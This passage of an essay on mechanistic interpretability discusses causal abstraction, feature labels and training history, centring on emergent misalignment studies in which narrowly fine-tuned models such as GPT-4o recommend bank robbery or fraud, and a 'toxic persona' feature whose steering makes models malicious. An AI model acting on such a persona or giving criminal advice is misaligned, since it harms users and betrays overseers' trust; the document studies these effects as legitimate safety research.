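We then run the network on the base input again, but replace the part that is supposed to hold the result for the right pair with the values it had on the source input. This is an *interchange intervention*. The algorithm now has "same" for both pairs, so it predicts "yes". The network gave "no" for both original inputs, so if it now outputs "yes", we can't have just copied its answer from the source input. Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and count how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

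The matching part is rarely a neat group of neurons. Geiger and others found no set of neurons that directly matched the algorithm's variables in the network they had trained on this task. They found a match after rotating the activations, which means describing the same activity along new directions, as a sparse autoencoder also does.

This approach gives "the right pair is the same" a clear causal role, and Geiger and colleagues suggest that in cases like this the role fixes the content. But suppose the network treats one pair of different objects as the same and gives the wrong answer. We can say that it misrepresented the pair, but we can also write a slightly different algorithm that includes this oddity, which the network carries out perfectly. The causal role alone doesn't settle which algorithm to use, so the network has made a mistake only if we have another reason to prefer the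 simpler algorithm, which fits it less well. Geiger and colleagues mention two possible reasons. The larger system might treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it, as on Buckner's theory, or simpler algorithms might make better predictions.

### Any algorithm in any network

A rotation is a simple way to redescribe a network's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers may use any reversible mapping instead, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses any information about the input and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

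The rough reason is that if the activations preserve every detail of the input, a complicated enough mapping can identify the input, compute what the algorithm's variable should be and select activations that lead to the required output. The mapping then performs the computation that we would otherwise attribute to the network.

Besides the proof, they ran experiments. In one, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Language models with random weights can't do the task, but with a flexible mapping they matched this algorithm on 100% of interchange interventions. One model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible mapping fitted it almost perfectly from the start of training.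 Linear mappings, which include rotations, fitted almost perfectly only once the model had finished training.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that we learn nothing from causal abstraction unless we assume something about how networks encode information. Researchers usually assume that the encoding is linear, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues accept that small networks can use non-linear codes, but say that nobody has yet found a non-linearly encoded variable with a causal role in a pretrained large language model.

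Geiger and colleagues accept the proof. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even when the mapping is contrived, because we could still use the mapping, at least in principle, to control the network. But they deny that this always explains much, since a good explanation should also let us predict what the network will do with inputs we haven't tried. If a child compares shapes and faces by the algorithm above and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we expect the child to manage the task with arrows. A mapping unrelated to how the network itself works gives us no basis for such a prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others, who used variables found with linear mappings to help predict how models would perform on variants of a task.

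This seems the right kind of reply, but the test has to be demanding. Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out examples, so the flexible mappings worked on new sentences of the same sort, even in random networks. Only success on new kinds of input, like the arrows, would be strong evidence. Geiger and colleagues also concede that, in that case, causal role alone is not enough for the representations that interest us, and that we need to know how the system learns.

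### Is there one right set of features?

According to a strong version of the feature hypothesis, a model's activations consist of one true set of features, whose interactions could explain everything the model does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether such a set exists. Feature splitting looks like a defect in the method only if there is a correct number of features to find. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which is the real level, and Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise divide a network in whichever way helps them understand, predict or control it.

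There are other reasons to doubt the strong version. Geiger and colleagues cite work showing that language models encode some things in several dimensions at once, in a way that can't be split into separate single directions. The transcoder's error terms don't belong to any feature, and the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas may be stored in the connections.

These objections do not rule out the weaker hypothesis that some directions in a model respond to a recognisable condition and affect the output accordingly. One autoencoder may give a single "Texas" feature and another twenty, for Texas law, Texas music and so on, and a researcher may prefer whichever suits the question, which is Egan's sort of reason. But when Lindsey and colleagues replaced a group of narrow Texas features with a California group, Claude answered "Sacramento", and that is a fact about Claude regardless of which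 features a researcher prefers.

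## Whether feature-level explanations add anything to training history

Claude's "Texas" features push it towards "Austin" because training gave them that effect. So someone could accept everything that the swap with California showed and still hold the *history-only view*, that a feature label such as "Texas" summarises how the model learned and adds nothing to the explanation of an output.

### The history-only argument

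The reasoning behind the view has four steps:

1. Training fixed which texts activate a feature and how the feature affects the output.
2. The weights and the prompt settle how probable each output is.
3. A feature label records a correlation that training produced.
4. So the label adds nothing to the explanation of an output.

The argument combines claims from different people. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) treat an automatically written label as evidence only of a correlation. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that a science of AI has to explain why models develop their behaviours, and complain that most research on the internals of finished models only describes them. They come close to the argument's conclusion but don't draw it, since they grant that explaining why a model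 gave a particular output has "some utility".

The claim that training fixed both sides of a feature is nearly right, as long as "training" means more than the data. The two-weight network could learn the same task with either sign, depending on its starting weights. Starting weights also matter in language models. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, describes work by Fehlauer and others, who compared models that had learned from the same texts in the same order but had started with different weights. The models' predictions became more alike early in training, then moved apart, and later slowly became alike again, though much less so in the smaller models. So the training texts alone don't determine how a model will turn out.

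The weights and the prompt determine the output, so once both are known, neither feature labels nor the training history helps to predict it. Anyone who discards the labels for this reason has to discard the history too.

Researchers write a feature's label after running the trained model on a sample of texts, which may not be the texts it learned from. The label is therefore better described as a claim about the current model than as a record of training. That claim can be wrong, as the label about Texas may be for the feature that responds to "Tex".

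Even if training history determines a model's features, it doesn't follow that describing those features adds nothing to an explanation. Soil, weather and the barrel determine how acidic a wine is, but a chemist who tests the wine with indicator paper still learns something that nobody could have worked out from the vineyard's weather records, and can use it to predict what a spill will do to a marble table. Biderman and colleagues give examples of how hard it is to predict an AI model's behaviour from its training data. Even when the dataset and its order are known, nobody can yet reliably predict which passages a large model will memorise without training it. If we want an image generator to show women as a certain share of engineers, giving them that share in the training images isn't enough.

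A defender of the view could reply that someone with unlimited computing power could work all of this out from the data and the starting weights. That may be true, but such a person would need neither the sentence "it learned from bad advice" nor the label. For everyone else, it is an open question which description of a model is more informative.

### Three explanations of one answer

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong answers to questions about car maintenance. (Fine-tuning is a short period of further training after pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.) They then asked it for ten ways to get money quickly. Its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

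This is an example of *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues had discovered the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure computer code. We can explain the answer about money by the fine-tuning data, by the weights or by labelled features:

| Explanation | This answer | The disposition | Prompts not yet tried |
|---|---|---|---|
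| Fine-tuning data: wrong advice about cars | Leaves the step from cars to crime unexplained | Explains why this version gives bad advice and the original doesn't | Supports a guess that advice about cars will be bad, but little about other subjects |
| Weights | Give the exact probability of every word | Contain the whole disposition, but in a form nobody can read | Give exact results, one prompt at a time |
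| Labelled features: a "toxic persona" became more active | Identify a likely part of the computation that pushed towards crime | Explain why bad advice on one subject goes with malice on others | Support a prediction of malice wherever such a character would show it |

The fine-tuning data explain the difference between two versions of GPT-4o, much as training explained why one rat presses the bar and its twin does not. If we had already seen many models become generally malicious after fine-tuning on bad advice in one narrow area, we could also use the data to predict that this one would. But that prediction would rest on a pattern we hadn't explained.

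We could use the weights to calculate the model's response to any new prompt, but only by running the model. Even after doing this for a thousand prompts, we would have to run it again for the next one.

The explanation by features is the only one of the three that connects the cars to the bank robbery in a way a person can follow, but it is also the least certain. Wang and colleagues measured the features' average activity over many prompts, so their results don't show how much the toxic persona contributed to this answer. To find that out, we would have to suppress the feature on this prompt, keep everything else the same, including any random choices of words, and see whether the bank robbery disappeared.

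### The toxic persona

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They had trained it on the activations of GPT-4o's pretrained version, assuming that the important features form during pretraining. They ran GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions of it on 44 prompts that might bring out malicious answers, and ranked the features by how much more active they were in the misaligned versions. They then *steered* the model with each of about 1,000 features near the top of the ranking, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. They chose the ten that most strongly controlled malicious behaviour while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

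The tenth-ranked feature, called "toxic persona", had the clearest effect. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chats it is also active on requests that the model play an unscrupulous character. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers in the style of a comic villain, while subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them behave better. Among the models in the study, the increase in this feature alone perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

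Wang and colleagues also trained models on good and bad answers mixed in different proportions. Malicious behaviour appeared when 25% of the health advice was bad, and when 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature was already much more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the model's own answers still showed no problem in tests.

The feature also separates cases that a brief description of the training would group together. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on flawed answers written by people sometimes made it give malicious answers too, but these came from models that were becoming incoherent, and the toxic persona feature was not very active in them. Wang and colleagues think this is probably a different effect. We would miss the difference if we looked only at the kind of data and the score, since both models learned from bad answers and gave some malicious ones.

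These results depend on the feature's activity, not on its label. An engineer could use feature 10 as an alarm without asking what it stands for. To find out what the label adds, we have to hold fixed the feature and the known effects of steering.

### What a label adds to an intervention

If we know how steering with a feature changed the answers to 44 prompts, we can say that the feature affected those answers without giving it a label. But Joshi and colleagues stress that such an experiment shows an effect only under the conditions tested.

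Joshi and colleagues use refusal, a model's declining to answer a harmful request, to illustrate how claims about activations differ in strength. If certain activations usually occur when the model refuses, we can use them to predict a refusal. If changing the activations makes refusals more common, we have a way to control refusal on prompts like those we tried. It is a stronger claim that changing the activations would have turned a particular harmful answer into a refusal. Even reliable control does not show that the model represents refusal, because the direction in which we change the activations may mix several things together. In their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, the wording of roughly half allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported.

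To predict how the model will respond to a prompt beyond these 44, we need a guess about what the feature does in general, and a label can supply one. If feature 10 stands for a toxic character, steering with it should make the model recommend crimes but needn't cause more factual errors. Wang and colleagues found this pattern, and also that steering with a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. However, they chose the features for their effects and interpreted them afterwards, so they didn't predict these results in advance.

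A later study comes closer to a fair test. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four smaller open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. For each model they listed the features whose activity had changed most. They chose about 30 features by their labels before steering with them, looking for behaviour such as manipulation, mockery and attempts to get round a model's restrictions. About a fifth of the chosen features made a well-behaved model malicious. Steering with the strongest made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers malicious, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

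For comparison, they steered with 50 features chosen at random from the same pool of most-changed features in each model. For each feature they recorded the highest rate of malicious answers it could produce without making more than 10% incoherent:

| Model | Average for features chosen by label | Average for random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
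| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

All the features in the pool had changed a good deal during fine-tuning. If the labels had added no information beyond that, the chosen features should have done no better than the random ones. Vetter and colleagues also found no correlation between the size of a feature's change and its power to produce malicious answers. The labels, which came from the texts that activate each feature, predicted the feature's effect on the output better than the size of its change did.

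The comparison isn't perfect, because Vetter and colleagues used more than labels. They also favoured features that had changed in several of the three subjects, and they tried extra steering strengths on promising ones. Four-fifths of the chosen features still failed. A feature that can make a healthy model malicious also doesn't always cause the malice in a misaligned one. Subtracting the features that had worked best in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to restore good behaviour across the three subjects.

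Still, this is probably the best direct evidence that labels add something. The labels may have worked because they summarised pretraining, as someone who holds the history-only view might argue, but nobody had that summary until researchers ran the finished models and wrote down what activated their features.

### Old content and a new role

The title of the 2026 paper *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* happens to contain "recruits", Dretske's word for what learning does to an indicator. The persona features may be a better case for his account than the rat. The timing objection was that the rat's state got its content only when it already caused pressing. If pretraining gave the toxic persona feature a content, the feature had that content before fine-tuning, so the content could help to explain what fine-tuning did to the feature.

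Several findings suggest that the feature existed before the harmful fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues' autoencoder had learned it from the pretrained model's activations, and steering with it made GPT-4o malicious without any such fine-tuning. They also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each answer rather than an example to copy. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that training may have drawn on something already in the model.

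But fine-tuning seems to have changed the feature in almost the opposite way from the rat's training. The light still caused the rat's state after training, but the state had a new effect. The persona feature could already make answers malicious, and fine-tuning gave it new causes, so that it now becomes active on ordinary requests for help. Vetter and colleagues mention a similar interpretation, in which fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the model's role as an assistant.

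Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning amplified this feature because more of the persona made the wrong answers in the data more probable, which reduced the error. If so, fine-tuning amplified it because of the effect it already had on the output. A direction that made bad advice about cars equally likely, but had no connection with villains, would have reduced the error just as well. The feature's causal role before fine-tuning therefore seems to explain its role afterwards. Its content avoids the timing objection, but again seems to add nothing to the explanation.

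Content does better at explaining why the damage spread to other subjects. A feature that stood only for faulty advice about cars would also have reduced the error, but strengthening it wouldn't have made the model recommend robbing banks. The toxic persona feature stands for a kind of speaker, and in GPT-4o's training texts, a speaker who gives reckless advice on one subject is probably more likely to recommend crimes on another. This is why amplifying one feature changed the answers on so many subjects. A list of the feature's effects would include both the bad car advice and the bank robbery, but it wouldn't explain why one feature produces both.

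A sceptic can reply that correlations in the pretraining texts explain this without any content that could be false. It is indeed hard to say when the feature's content would be false. If the feature is active while the model reads about a kindly nurse, it may misrepresent her as toxic. But when the model writes its own answer, an active persona feature helps to make the speaker toxic, so it seems more like an intention than a report. The persona case shows that what a feature responded to earlier can help to explain behaviour that developed later. Whether that counts as an explanation by content depends on cases like the nurse, which these studies did not test.

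Some explanations of emergent misalignment don't need a persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes one by Minegishi and colleagues. In superposition, some features' directions lie close together, so fine-tuning that strengthens one feature can also strengthen those near it. Harmless-looking training could then amplify toxic features that happen to be nearby. The paper objects that Minegishi and colleagues offer their derivation as an intuition and don't measure the changes that training makes. Their explanation may also leave a role for content, because they think directions are close when the things they stand for often occurred together in pretraining.

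*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep its personas distinct and stable. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful answers while also training it to preserve its questionnaire answers in other personas. If the assistant still became malicious, a shift towards a harmful persona could occur without a general collapse. That would support the explanation by persona features, though it wouldn't show that all emergent misalignment happens in this way.

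The most direct test would be to remove the villains from the pretraining data, fine-tune the resulting model on bad advice about cars, and see whether it still becomes malicious on other topics. Vetter and colleagues say this was beyond their computing budget.

### Accurate labels in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether features have accurate labels only in networks that have learned something. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and the randomised models and had a language model label a sample of the features.

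Heap and colleagues scored each label by showing a language model texts with certain tokens marked and asking it whether those tokens activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the labels scored about as well when the weights were random as when they were trained. The gap was bigger in the smaller models. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control test that kept the trained weights but replaced each word in the input with fresh random numbers every time it occurred.

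A scrambled network can't write sensible text, but it still turns the word "river" into much the same numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction that responds to "river". The label "the word *river*" is accurate for that direction. Heap and colleagues found that features in the scrambled models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they stood for something more abstract.

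Other tests distinguish trained networks from random ones better. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gave only slightly higher label scores to features from a trained model than to features from a random one. But the trained model's features did much better on most of the tests that used known answers, including one that measures how well a few features can detect a given property of a text.

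So a high label score is poor evidence that a feature helps to explain what a model does, because a scrambled network, which does nothing useful, can have features with equally good scores. This is also a problem for the history-only view, because a scrambled network has learned nothing, so an accurate label for one of its features can't be a summary of its training.

### Control without an autoencoder

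Researchers can also steer a model without looking for features. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who subtracted the average activations on good answers from the average on malicious ones. Adding the resulting direction made a well-behaved model malicious, and removing it from many different misaligned models improved them. This method takes one subtraction, whereas Wang and colleagues needed 2.1 million features and a long search.

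Comparisons between the two approaches have given mixed results. Wang and colleagues cite studies from 2024 in which steering with autoencoder features did not consistently match simpler methods, and a 2025 study by Arad and others that suggests it can compete if researchers choose the features more carefully. In their own work, Wang and colleagues made faster progress with the autoencoder than with simpler methods, because it gave them a ready-made list of hypotheses to test.

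Autoencoder features also have a weak record in *probes*, small classifiers that detect a property of a text from a model's activations. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and others in which probes that used these features failed on texts unlike their training texts. Joshi and colleagues think the training texts varied too little to settle which features should carry over to new ones, and they don't conclude that autoencoders are useless.

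Joshi and colleagues use sentiment and topic to show how two labels can fit the same feature. If every cheerful text in a collection is about holidays and every gloomy one is about illness, nothing in the data distinguishes a cheerfulness feature from a holiday feature. An intervention may also have the same effect under either description. A gloomy text about a holiday would distinguish them, because a holiday feature should respond to it and a cheerfulness feature should not. They argue that for a finding to generalise, researchers need evidence that rules out the alternatives that would behave differently in the new conditions.

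The toxic persona label has the same kind of problem. The chat passages that activate the feature most strongly include both offensive text and attempts to persuade a model to ignore its restrictions. We could test these separately with a villain's speech from an ordinary novel and a polite request to ignore the rules.

These comparisons count against autoencoders more than against labels. Soligo and colleagues' direction also responds to some texts and not to others, so researchers could label it and test the label on new prompts. If a simple subtraction finds directions as well as an autoencoder does, researchers don't need to train an autoencoder, but they would still want to know what a direction responds to before relying on it in a new situation.

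### Training as the thing to study

Biderman and colleagues want researchers to treat models as snapshots of a changing process, an approach that one of them, Naomi Saphra, had argued for in 2023. They think AI researchers try to "fix it in post", much as a film crew does when it ignores a mistake during shooting and hopes that someone will repair it in post-production. An explanation of why a finished model gave a certain output applies to one set of weights, whereas an account of how training produces that kind of behaviour can apply to every model produced by the same training process.

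One of their main examples is the induction head, a part of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads appear abruptly early in training, just as models get better at using examples in the prompt. Later studies found that models may come to rely less on these heads as they memorise tasks in their weights. So the claim that a head helps the model learn from examples in its prompt may be true at one stage of training and much less true later.

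Chen and colleagues found that their language models suddenly developed an internal representation of sentence structure and then improved at grammar. Timing alone doesn't establish that the first change caused the second, so the researchers intervened in training. They changed when the representation developed and confirmed that it caused the later improvement. The intervention resembles reversing a weight in the two-weight network halfway through its training, but in a language model.

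Trott and a colleague tracked how models learn to tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The models began to do this after about 1,000 training steps. In a small Pythia model, certain attention heads began to connect "lamb" with the word before it at about the same time. When the researchers disabled these heads, the model got worse at distinguishing the senses. Disabling them earlier in training made no difference, because the model hadn't yet learned to tell the senses apart.

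Trott is careful not to call these attention heads "disambiguation heads". When the researchers varied the sentences, the heads in smaller models were rather fragile, as if they only attended to the previous word. Heads in larger models were less affected when the clue was in a different position. Following a head through training therefore did not show which label was right, and the researchers needed new sentences to find out.

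These studies make a good case for explaining models by their history, but not for the history-only view. A complete record of a training run would list every batch of text and every change to the weights, but reading it wouldn't help anyone understand the model better. Biderman and colleagues, like Trott, recommend histories that describe when an induction head formed or when a model came to represent sentence structure, and these descriptions depend on labels for parts of the network.

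Even the claim that an output came from certain training data can mean two things. According to Biderman and colleagues, it may be about what would happen if we reshuffled the data and trained again, or about how each example affected this particular model in its actual training run. The answers can differ because examples that come later in training usually have more influence.

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace persona features to their sources. The pretraining data of their four models aren't public, so they searched a million web documents from an open collection for those that most activated each of 23 features. They found many stories about villains and domination, as well as sarcastic blog posts. This shows what sort of text the features respond to, but not that such texts created the features.

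The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the documents they had found. For 21 of the 23 features, training on the feature's own top 1,000 documents made that feature more active. However, the models didn't become coherently malicious, even when the researchers tidied the documents and presented them as answers to prompts. In the best attempt, 4.6% of answers were malicious and 32% were incoherent. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. After fine-tuning on these, Gemma 3 gave up to 10.4% malicious answers, with less than 10% incoherent. When the questions and answers were based on random documents, the same model gave 4.0% malicious answers at the same learning rate.

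The subject of the documents therefore mattered, but so did either their form or the style of the model that rewrote them. Someone who knew only that a model had learned from stories about villains would probably have made the wrong prediction, and so might someone who knew only that the persona feature had become more active.

### Explanations inside the network

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that neural networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. If we know only how a model learned and how often it has been right, we have to treat its answers like an oracle's. We may have good grounds for trusting them, but those grounds don't include how the model reached them.

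On their account, a network that can handle new cases must have learned some of the regularities in its training data. The ideal explanation of its behaviour, which they call the *ur-explanation*, describes the computations it performs on its learned representations. A researcher's explanation is faithful if its steps match what happens inside the network layer by layer, so predicting the right outputs isn't enough. In the Dallas case, "it looked up Dallas and found Austin" gives the right answer but would be unfaithful to a network that goes through "Texas".

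A full list of the weights would match the network exactly, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation to compress the facts in a way that helps people understand them. A zip file, for example, compresses data without making it easier to understand. Labels are useful here because a label such as "Texas" stands for many slightly different activation patterns, and someone who knows what those patterns have in common can predict how the network will treat Houston.

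Saying that the network contains an explanation is a little misleading. The pins inside a lock determine which key opens it, and a locksmith can explain the lock by describing them, but the pins themselves aren't an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main claim still holds, because the locksmith's description can be more or less faithful to the pins.

Williams and colleagues raised a more serious worry, that a network may not have one right set of features. Biderman and colleagues cite work showing that autoencoders with different random starting points can learn different features from the same model. Joshi and colleagues argue that our evidence usually narrows the possible explanations to a group, not to a single one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ur-explanation is unique. They may be right that the network carries out only one computation, but researchers still wouldn't know from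 this which labels belong to the ur-explanation.

A perfectly faithful explanation of a finished network can still leave out something that its training history explains. Biderman and colleagues describe neurons in image classifiers that respond to only one class of object. Researchers hoped that these neurons, which seemed easy to interpret, would show how the networks worked. But in 2021 Leavitt and Morcos found that such neurons could harm a network's performance, and in 2023 Ranadive and colleagues showed that they were left over from an early stage of training. A faithful explanation of the finished network could show that these neurons don't help it classify anything, but we have to look at its early training to see why it has them.
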